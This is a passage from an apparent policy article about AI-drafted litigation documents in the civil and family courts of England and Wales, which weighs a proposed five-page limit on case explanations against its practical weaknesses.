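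*Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict" in family justice. The CJC's remit does not cover family courts, but a boundary dispute between neighbours could also escalate if each asks a chatbot for a firmer reply.

It is unclear how common any of this is. The accounts of Birss's speech and of the final report contain no figures for AI-drafted claims. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that a review found the justice system measures AI's performance only by operational efficiency, not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Anyone weighing the benefits against the burden therefore has to rely on judges' impressions and a few striking cases. These probably exaggerate the burden, because a 300-page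 skeleton argument is more likely to make the news than a clear two-page claim.

### A five-page limit

Birss himself proposed a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining the case, with as many exhibits as the litigant wanted. Rose reported that he called this an "incredibly simple" solution. He pointed out that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already limit the length of documents, while lower courts do not. He added, "I propose to do it." A month later he became Master of the Rolls, which gives him far more scope to introduce a limit than he had as chair of the working group, although a change to the rules or practice directions would still need the usual approvals. None of the accounts of the final report lists a page limit among its recommendations.

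A page limit is much more practical than a declaration because court staff can count the pages, and the court does not have to define AI or trust anyone to be honest about using it. It also directly reduces the burden on opponents. In the example of the 300-page skeleton, reading time would fall from ten hours to ten minutes, plus the time needed for the exhibits.

A litigant could get around the five-page limit by moving the other 295 pages into an appendix of exhibits. The limit might also be hardest on people who do not use AI. A chatbot can cut a long story to five pages in seconds, but an angry person writing alone, without knowing which facts matter legally, may find that very difficult. Judges would need to be able to relax the limit for them, and for the occasional claim that really is complicated.

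It would do little to improve accuracy. A five-page document can cite a dozen cases that do not exist, so judges would still have to ask where the cases came from.
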